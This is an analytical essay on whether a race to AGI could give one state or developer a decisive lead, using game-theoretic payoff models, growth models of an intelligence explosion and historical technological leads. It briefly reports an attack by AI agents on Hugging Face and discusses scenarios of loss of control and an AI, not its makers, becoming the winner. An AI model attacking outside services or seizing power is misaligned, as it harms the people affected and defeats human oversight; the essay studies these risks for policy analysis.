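Each state has a strong reason to deploy early when the winner takes everything. If the two share the value equally, neither wants to go first, because the leader pays for the investment and gets nothing extra in return. When the follower's share, S, is 0.2, going first is still better by 43, and with these numbers the incentive only disappears when S reaches about 0.47. Critics of the endgame claim therefore have to show more than that the follower gets something.

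Tan uses the name "suicide region" for cases where a state deploys even though it expects a loss. If V is only 50 and S is 0, the leader can expect −5 and the follower −40, so the state deploys. Doubling D to 400 lowers these payoffs to −45 and −80, but going first is still better by 35, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter deployment. It would in a nuclear stand-off, because a country that holds its fire can expect to survive as long as its rival also holds fire.

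Tan takes S to be about zero, citing Bostrom's book for the claim that AGI would give the first mover superintelligent capabilities that dominate every field. Nothing in the equations supports this. Tan also defines S as a market share, which is an awkward measure of what a state fears to lose. A follower with 40 percent of the revenue might still be defenceless, and a working nuclear deterrent might protect one with only 5 percent.

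The result also depends on each state expecting the other to deploy if it holds back. If neither state would then deploy, holding back would be worth 0, and a state that expected to lose 5 by deploying would wait. Tan replies that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

Tan proposes, among other remedies, a windfall clause, which is a treaty in which the winner promises to share its gains. This would raise S, but a winner that had complete domination could break the treaty without penalty. The clause works best when the prize is not decisive, but in that case the follower may get a large share without any treaty.

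### Which payoffs remove the incentive to race

Supporters of racing usually describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the payoffs they attribute to this view, then change them in stages, one for each part of their argument. The numbers are payoffs to one side, and only their order is meant to matter.

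| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best reply if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| The prize is also doubtful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either |
| Cooperation also brings gains | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back |

The added danger makes a race between both sides worse, but a state still does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a cautious rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a reckless one. The incentive to race against a cautious rival disappears only when the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. Even then, a state loses nothing by racing, and does better than it would by holding back if its rival also races. A state has a positive reason to hold back only in the last row, where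 agreements, and perhaps deterrence, raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5.

A state facing a cautious rival will race if racing alone has a higher payoff than mutual restraint. Lowering the value of the prize can change that choice, and so can raising the value of mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 5, the state would hold back even if racing alone were still worth 4. So the case against racing doesn't depend entirely on doubts about the prize. The tables may also overstate the payoff of racing alone, because they subtract for the added danger only when both sides race, and a state that raced alone could cause a catastrophe too.

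In the last row, the best reply to a rival that races is still to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if confident that the other will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion. They accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that a race for it would be so dangerous that the problem is one of trust.

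A study from the research organisation RAND reduces the choice to one inequality. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to get there receives A and the second B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A cautious country has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

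(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, x is 0.2 and c is 10. If second place is worth 20, the left side is 24 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If second place is worth 80 and the danger is unchanged, the left side is 6 and mutual caution becomes stable.

Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A or B. They define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI and assume that exactly one country will develop it. In their version with repeated rounds, ordinary returns from AI count for more the longer AGI takes to arrive. This can make caution easier to sustain, but in the simplest case only if careful development earns more in the meantime than racing ahead alone. That seems doubtful when customers pay for the newest model. Even this version ends as soon as one country gets AGI. They acknowledge that an advantage for the second mover would change the game.

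A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes in a footnote that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. Racing still isn't always the best choice. If winning is worth W, losing control costs K, and the winner loses control with probability q, then racing alone beats mutual restraint only if

q < W / (W + K).

The threshold is 10 percent if loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that with AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, building and firing are the same act, so a country that holds back can't retaliate. Ash thought that restraint could work only if the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". By this formula, a threshold that high would require winning to be better than doom is bad. A commenter replied that it might be, since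 the winner could gain the resources of the whole universe.

These results are compatible with Tan's. In all of these games, a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, and the danger doesn't affect that choice because it is present either way. The games differ on whether a state should be sure that its rival will race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

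### Racing for a prize that isn't there

Players act on what they believe the payoffs are. Suppose second place is really worth 80 in the RAND example, but both governments believe it is worth 20. Both accelerate, which lowers each one's payoff by 10, even though the true payoffs gave neither a reason to start the race.

A government that doesn't believe in a single prize may still race if it thinks its rival believes in one. Suppose the last row of the table is correct and country A knows it. Country B doesn't believe in a single prize either, but A thinks that B does and will race whatever happens. A then races to get 1 instead of 0. B sees A racing and does the same, so each gets 1 instead of 5.

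A may start racing if it has some doubt that B will hold back, even if it isn't certain that B will race. If we take the numbers literally, and p is the chance that B holds back, then A can expect 5p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better if p is above one third. If A thinks that being the only one to race is worth 4 instead of 3, p has to be above one half. A speech that makes a rival look more determined to race can therefore start a race by lowering p, even if the technology hasn't changed.

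Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. They argued in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. By their reasoning, a government that starts racing because it thinks a race is inevitable may persuade its rival of the same. The belief might also lead a government to attack a rival's AI project before the project is finished. Although such beliefs can start a race, they can't make AI decisive, so a race between governments is evidence of what they expect but very weak evidence that anyone can win for good.

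States can race even when they know that the value will be shared, if each believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In Tan's example with equal shares, suppose each state thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Leading is still worth −5, but following now looks worth −25, because a rival that seems more careless would be in charge. Both states therefore want to go first, although their estimates can't all be correct.

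Better information might correct some of these beliefs, but the models seem to differ on whether it helps. Abraham and colleagues want countries to verify each other's pace of development, while in *Racing to the Precipice* teams are safest when they know nothing. The results differ mostly because the players learn different things. Proof that a rival is keeping an agreement makes restraint safer, but proof that it is close behind makes caution more likely to lose the race. Tan expects monitoring to reassure states while AGI is far off, but thinks a lagging state might rush out an unsafe system if it learned that its rival was about to deploy. That state would have much less reason to rush if it expected a large share of the value from second place.

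## Growth models of whether a lead widens

The game models assume a value for second place, but that value would depend on how far behind the follower was when it mattered. Growth models partly address this by showing how the gap between two developers would change as AI took over more of the research.

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, four months apart. If the leader's capability after t months is A(t), the follower's is A(t − 4), and the leader is ahead by a factor of

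A(t) / A(t − 4).

If the lead stays at four months, the leader's advantage is the factor by which the leader has grown in the past four months. The advantage therefore stays the same if growth is steady, rises if growth speeds up and shrinks if growth slows down.

If capability doubles every four months, a leader who is four months ahead is always twice as capable as the follower. If capability instead grows as a power of time, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. For example, if capability is proportional to the square of the time since the start, the same leader is 2.25 times as capable as the follower one year after starting, but only 7 percent more capable after ten years.

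The advantage explodes if growth is hyperbolic, which means that the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability:

dA/dt = kA², with the solution A = 1 / (k(t* − t)).

Capability then goes to infinity at a date t*. When the leader is s months from its date, the follower is s + 4 months from its own, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + 4/s. This factor is about 1.3 a year before the leader's date, 5 a month before, and about 18 a week before. In that last week the follower is improving faster than ever but still falling further behind.

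The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A hyperbola may fit growth for a while, as an exponential does, until some limit takes effect. If both developers face the same limit, the follower reaches it four months after the leader and the lead disappears. A huge lead might therefore last only a few months, which may be too short to use it.

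"Twice as capable" also needs a unit. Ord points out that the same improvement in chess programs has been roughly linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that twice the effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that 18 times as much is worth about 19. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. So a week before its date, the hyperbolic leader would be ahead by slightly more than the difference between those two models. That is a large gap, but nobody can tell from the number of points whether one state could disarm another.

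### Copying the leader

A follower that copies the leader doesn't have to take the same path at the same speed. If copying cuts the lag from four months to one, the leader's advantage under steady doubling falls from a factor of 2 to 1.2. On the hyperbolic path, a month before the date, it falls from 5 to 2, and a week before, it falls from 18 to about 5. Copying helps the follower a lot, but any remaining lag still produces a growing gap as long as growth keeps speeding up.

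Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives several reasons why copying is hard to stop. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of performance against computing power, which made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can train their own models on the output of any model a company sells access to. They can also take apart chips and robots they buy.

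A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying will decline sharply once AIs do the research, because no human will know the important secrets and no human spy can get a job in a company made up of AIs in a data centre. The commenter also expects that stopping the AIs from leaking would be easy, and that a developer further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

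The point about human spies is good, but rivals can also learn from a model's output as customers. A leader can prevent this by keeping the model to itself, but it then gives up revenue it could have spent on chips. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also casts doubt on the claim that AIs are easy to keep from leaking.

### When growth speeds up

Whether growth speeds up depends on a race between two effects. Better AI does more research, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Most models of AI research express this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

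dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The faster ideas get harder to find, the higher the exponent β is.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

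dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. If r is above 1, growth speeds up, because each doubling of efficiency supplies more than enough extra labour for the next. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

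The following table applies this to the two developers. Both have fixed computing power, and capability is currently doubling every four months. The exponents are illustrative (0.5 and 0.6 in either order, or equal).

| Years from now | Leader's advantage if r = 0.83 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
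| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 32 |

With r = 1.2, growth goes to infinity after nearly five years. But for the first two years the leader's advantage grows slowly, which gives the follower time to copy, buy chips or negotiate. The simple hyperbola with A² is much more abrupt, but it can't occur in this model because it would require λ − β = 1, and λ is at most 1 while β is above zero.

### Estimates of the returns

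Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run an algorithm at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. In that case, the first AI systems that can automate all AI research might produce far better ones within months, without new chips.

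Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run, and each new model could take months to train. They expect both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adds estimates of the initial speed-up and of how far software is from its limits. But both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so they are not independent evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it plausible that returns are high enough for hyperbolic growth but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

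Cunningham and colleagues use a different test, based on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort increases with AI capability, and how much capability increases with better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

They use 1 for the first quantity, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5. The feedback therefore sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch index makes research at least about 15 percent more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). To estimate the actual figure, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This gives about 9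 percent per point, below the threshold, and they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is rough, and small changes reverse the answer. One estimate in their table has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the first quantity rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. But if the true productivity gain was only twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain per point falls to about 4 percent and the feedback is again too weak. The 9 percent figure is also an average since early 2025. They expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

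Feedback below the threshold still makes research faster, so it is compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. But with feedback below the threshold, the acceleration couldn't continue for long without more people or chips.

Even past the threshold, an explosion might not last. Amdahl's law applies to training as well. If AI can improve only one of two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, training can become at most twice as efficient. The leader would grow quickly for a while and then stall, and the follower would narrow the gap. Better algorithms may also help little until a developer has enough computing power to exploit them, so a leader short of chips could stall too.

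AI may also improve quickly at work whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, and much more slowly at everything else. The leader's advantage could then become enormous in algorithms and mathematics without growing much in military planning or manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. But they warn that developers who differ only slightly in technical skill could still end up with very different amounts of power.

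### Ord on generation time, and Thorstad's doubts

Developers improve AI in steps, though equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous. Ord calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the generation time. In a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

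Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. A fixed minimum time for training a model would rule this out, however much each generation improves on the last. He thinks such a minimum is very likely, since a new chip-making process takes years and a better training method takes months.

This makes the most extreme curves less plausible, but the follower can still fall further behind. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If this pattern continued, capability would never become infinite at a finite date. But a leader with a four-month head start would be 2.4 times as capable as its rival after four months, about 7 times after eight and about 18 times after a year.

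A lead can widen even if growth doesn't keep accelerating. Ord notes that AI might simply make research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve. In the example where capability doubles every four months, a leader that automated its research four months before its rival would complete ten doublings before the rival automated its own. The leader would then be about 1,000 times ahead in effective compute, or some 45 points on the Epoch index if the current relationship still held. That gap would persist as long as both continued at the new pace. A single large jump in speed could therefore matter more than whether r is slightly above 1.

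Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because a process that looks weak now may strengthen later, and vice versa. He suggests that regulators require laboratories to report their generation times.

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions themselves in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Rendall and colleagues count among what may be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered. His reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up the whole process, and computers eventually reach physical limits. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

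The chess example is weaker than it looks, because its linear gains are measured in Elo ratings and Ord's point about units applies. The models already use β to represent ideas getting harder to find, which prevents an explosion only if it outweighs the growth in AI labour. In Thorstad's favour, Cunningham and colleagues report that fields from agriculture to semiconductors have long needed ever more research effort to keep up steady growth. But people did that research, and a better crop variety doesn't produce more agronomists. Thorstad's strongest point is about the burden of proof, because the estimates of r are too uncertain to support confidence in an explosion.

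### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers conducted in 2023, asked respondents how likely it was that an argument for explosive progress was broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

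The typical answer was "41–60%", as it had been in the two earlier rounds since 2016. Only a few hundred people answered the question in each round. From this and two related questions, the survey paper concluded that the median participant did not expect an explosion but gave it a substantial probability.

The question is about the whole world's technology, not one developer's lead, and it assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. A respondent could think the argument correct and still expect every country to benefit equally. But a tenfold speed-up would turn a four-month lead into a very large gap if only one side had it at first.

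Some later evidence points to more doubt about the near term. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8 percent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that researchers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence for one as preliminary but the stakes as high enough for governments to start preparing urgently.

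### One project or many

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether a lead in AI would widen. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) lists their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-foom debate*, where "foom" means a sudden leap in an AI's power.

Hanson expected AI to improve through many small innovations from many contributors. Projects would trade tools, hire one another's staff and copy what worked, as farmers and manufacturers had done when their economies began to grow faster. To widen its lead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought a single project could do this once its AI was good enough to improve itself without outside help. The gains would stay in that one system.

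In terms of the growth equation, they disagreed about whether A, the stock of software and ideas, is shared by all developers or separate for each. If it is shared, even hyperbolic growth advances all developers together, and a four-month lead stays unimportant. If each developer has its own stock, the leader gets further ahead whenever growth speeds up. So Hanson could be right about who would benefit even if r is well above 1.

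The development of language models partly fits both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. It has taken huge data centres and thousands of researchers, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small team's sudden breakthrough. But it has produced general models that do many kinds of work, rather than a separate invention for each, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes defended something close to Yudkowsky's scenario, while conceding that most people in AI safety regard it as extremely unlikely or already refuted. He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, but that somebody will eventually find a different, fairly simple learning algorithm that can. His evidence is the human brain. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any further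 change to the brain's design. Eight billion people share that design, and someone who wants to do industrial design can learn it. Byrnes therefore draws almost the opposite lesson from the eight billion brains, that a single good algorithm can do a great deal.

Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models. A team of ninety could do 30 person-years of work in four months. A follower four months behind might therefore not yet have an impressive system when the leader reached superintelligence, even if no AI had improved itself. Byrnes expects the AI to be the winner rather than the people who made it.

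He also expects that training such a system would take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card can supply. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one as soon as they learned the method, so the leader would have to act before it leaked. His scenario depends on an algorithm nobody has discovered. He replies that inventors can miss a simple idea for a very long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. That makes an undiscovered algorithm possible, but it gives no reason to think that getting from there to superintelligence would take so little work.

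### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Even someone who agrees with Hanson about the pace of change can expect a decisive lead. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, thirty years of industrial-era progress would take between about four months and three years. An army with a thirty-year technological lead might win easily, so a lead of months could be enough even if no single breakthrough stood out. Kokotajlo also thinks conquests could begin before the world economy visibly speeds up, as colonial conquests did.

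This argument is sound but incomplete, because the leader would also have only four months to do everything else it has to do. If factories, shipyards and armies also changed 100 times faster, that would be enough time to equip a new army. If only research sped up, the leader would have four months to turn thirty years of designs into weapons at something like today's building speeds.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no single step in capability need be decisive. If progress is continuous, the follower soon gets whatever the leader has now, and it can prepare for what the leader will have next. This argument is persuasive if the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. It is less so if the leader is 1,000 times as capable, because a gap that builds up in many small steps can be as dangerous as one that opens in a single leap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that people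 who expect an intelligence explosion have more reason to expect a decisive advantage.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson's essay for Forethought applies the same mathematics to whole economies, and asks whether a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Under exponential growth at equal rates, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. Once AI and robots can do all the work, however, output buys more labour, which produces more output, and growth may keep accelerating. In Davidson's simplest version, each country's output follows

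Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting size. A country twice as large reaches its blow-up date in half the time. On this curve a smaller economy is just a later one, so a difference in size works like a lead in time. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country gained access to AI at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026)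 also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest.

A country with more than half the world's output would still need other countries' products, such as Dutch machines for making chips. Davidson answers that it could decouple gradually, or use the threat of decoupling to get favourable terms. If a bloc making up 51 percent of the world outgrew the other 49, a majority within the bloc might later do the same to the remaining members, and fear of this could keep the bloc from forming. A single country has less to fear, because its government can stop its regions from breaking away.

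Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader would have plenty of AI labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. American companies would compete to sell AI services to a German manufacturer, for example. Its staff would use them to build advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban some of American companies' most profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their current export controls on chips.

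One objection is that if AI research and industrial growth accelerate together, diffusion may come too late. Even a small country with a six-month lead in AI might have more than half of the industrial capacity that matters for further growth by the time the rest of the world caught up. But it would have to build that capacity in six months from a small industrial base, without its rivals attacking it or cutting off its imports.

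Davidson also considers a race for unclaimed resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 60 percent of world output could seize more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources, its moderate lead would become overwhelming. If each country instead got a share proportional to its economy, these resources would help a dominant country stay dominant but could not make it dominant.

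## What past technological leads decided

Researchers can use growth models to estimate how far a leader might pull ahead, but not what it could then make other people do. The best evidence on that comes from earlier technological leads. The important facts about each are how long it lasted, how large it was, whether the leader used it to control others, and what ended it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

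People who expect an endgame often cite the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States tested its first on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted just over four years. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that superintelligence would be a decisive strategic advantage "in the same sense as nukes". He says a country with such a monopoly can attack and "automatically win", or give up its advantage and face a cold war. He adds that von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947.

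The size of the US stockpile makes an automatic victory in 1947 very doubtful. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, and CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* lists the same figures alongside Soviet ones.

| Year | US bombs, official count | US bombs, higher series | Soviet bombs |
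|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1,436 | 120 |

The two American series differ because every figure in the higher one is the average of two successive official figures, rounded up where necessary. For example, the official counts for 1948 and 1949 are 50 and 170, and the higher series gives their average, 110, for 1948. The higher series is probably an estimate of year-end totals from counts made around the middle of each year, so it isn't independent evidence of a larger arsenal.

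Even the official figures overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs and no complete weapon. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, each bomb weighed over five tons, and a trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one. In mid-1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them.

Very few Americans knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Brien McMahon, the senator mainly responsible for writing the country's atomic energy law, asked whether the United States had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". Moscow may have known more than most of Congress, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed it figures on American production of uranium and plutonium.

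Wellerstein writes in *Why build so many nukes?* that the scientists who built the first bombs would have considered 100 to 200 more than enough. The United States reached that number only as its monopoly was ending, and by then its military doubted that it was enough. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army advancing into Western Europe. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) makes a similar point about a smaller attack in 1945. The Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities might only have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

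### Preventive war and international control

One way Bostrom describes in which the United States might have turned its nuclear monopoly into a singleton was to build up its arsenal and then threaten, or carry out, a first strike against any country that started a nuclear programme. Von Neumann favoured a first strike, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a longtime opponent of war, wanted to threaten one to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The forum discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* quotes von Neumann's best-known remark on the subject: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" Biographers usually date the remark to 1950, after the Soviet test.

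The other way was to trade the monopoly for an international authority. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, would have given a United Nations agency control of uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. The United States would have surrendered its bombs only once the controls were working. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The Soviet government proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs first.

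The monopoly also brought little control by less drastic means. In June 1948, when the United States had about fifty atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The United States also supplied West Berlin by air until the blockade ended.

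A shortage of bombs explains much of this restraint before 1949, but not all of it. In 1950 a major review of American strategy, NSC-68, rejected a surprise attack partly because it might fail and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. A participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* infers that what counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on one's values. A government that refuses to kill millions of people needs a much larger lead than one that is willing to.

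Bostrom accepts that a nuclear war would have done enormous harm, but thinks that using a lead does less harm as the lead grows. He imagines a country that could safely disarm every other country at the press of a button without killing anyone. Truman never had that option, so his restraint is weak evidence of what a government with it would do. It is better evidence of what a leader would do if the only way to win were a very destructive war.

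### How much espionage mattered

The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American design, which Fuchs and other spies had supplied. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1951. Those two extra years would have been far more valuable to the United States than the first two, because its arsenal grew from nine bombs in 1946 to 438 in 1951. But the Soviet Union could not use the design until it had uranium ore and reactors, which the spies could not supply.

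The American lead continued after August 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, for some time afterwards. In 1953 it still had roughly ten times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* says the Soviet Union had 300 to 400 warheads by that year, which would have made retaliation more certain, but CNDP's figure is 120.

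### Was four years a typical lead?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important, for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
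| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The median lag is 20 months, so the atomic monopoly was unusually long. These lags depend on the choice of milestone. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb is measured to a Soviet test in 1955, because the 1953 test used a different and weaker design. Bostrom dates intercontinental missiles by deployment, but the Soviet Union was about 15 months ahead in the first full-range test flight.

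The longest lead, in missiles with several warheads, gave the United States no control over the Soviet Union, which already had enough missiles to retaliate. A follower therefore doesn't need to match the leader's invention if it can defend itself another way. China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years, with the death penalty for anyone who revealed the technique. The monopoly brought China a great deal of trade but no power to command the Romans who bought the cloth.

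Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography (which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key) in the early 1970s. Academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. The lag was still a few years, no shorter than the lags for bombs and missiles.

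### British industrialisation

Britain's industrial lead lasted roughly a century, from the 1780s to the 1880s. According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, Britain produced about 2 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 23 percent in 1880. Its share of total world output was much smaller, about 9 percent in 1870 by Angus Maddison's estimates, because most of the world's people still farmed.

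Britain controlled far more than 9 percent of the world. Its empire peaked after the First World War at about a quarter of the world's land and people. In the First Opium War, which ended in 1842, Britain defeated China, whose economy was several times larger, partly by sending steam-powered gunboats up its rivers. Britain took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports to trade, but it never governed China. A lead in one military technology can outweigh a big disadvantage in economic size without giving the winner control of the whole country.

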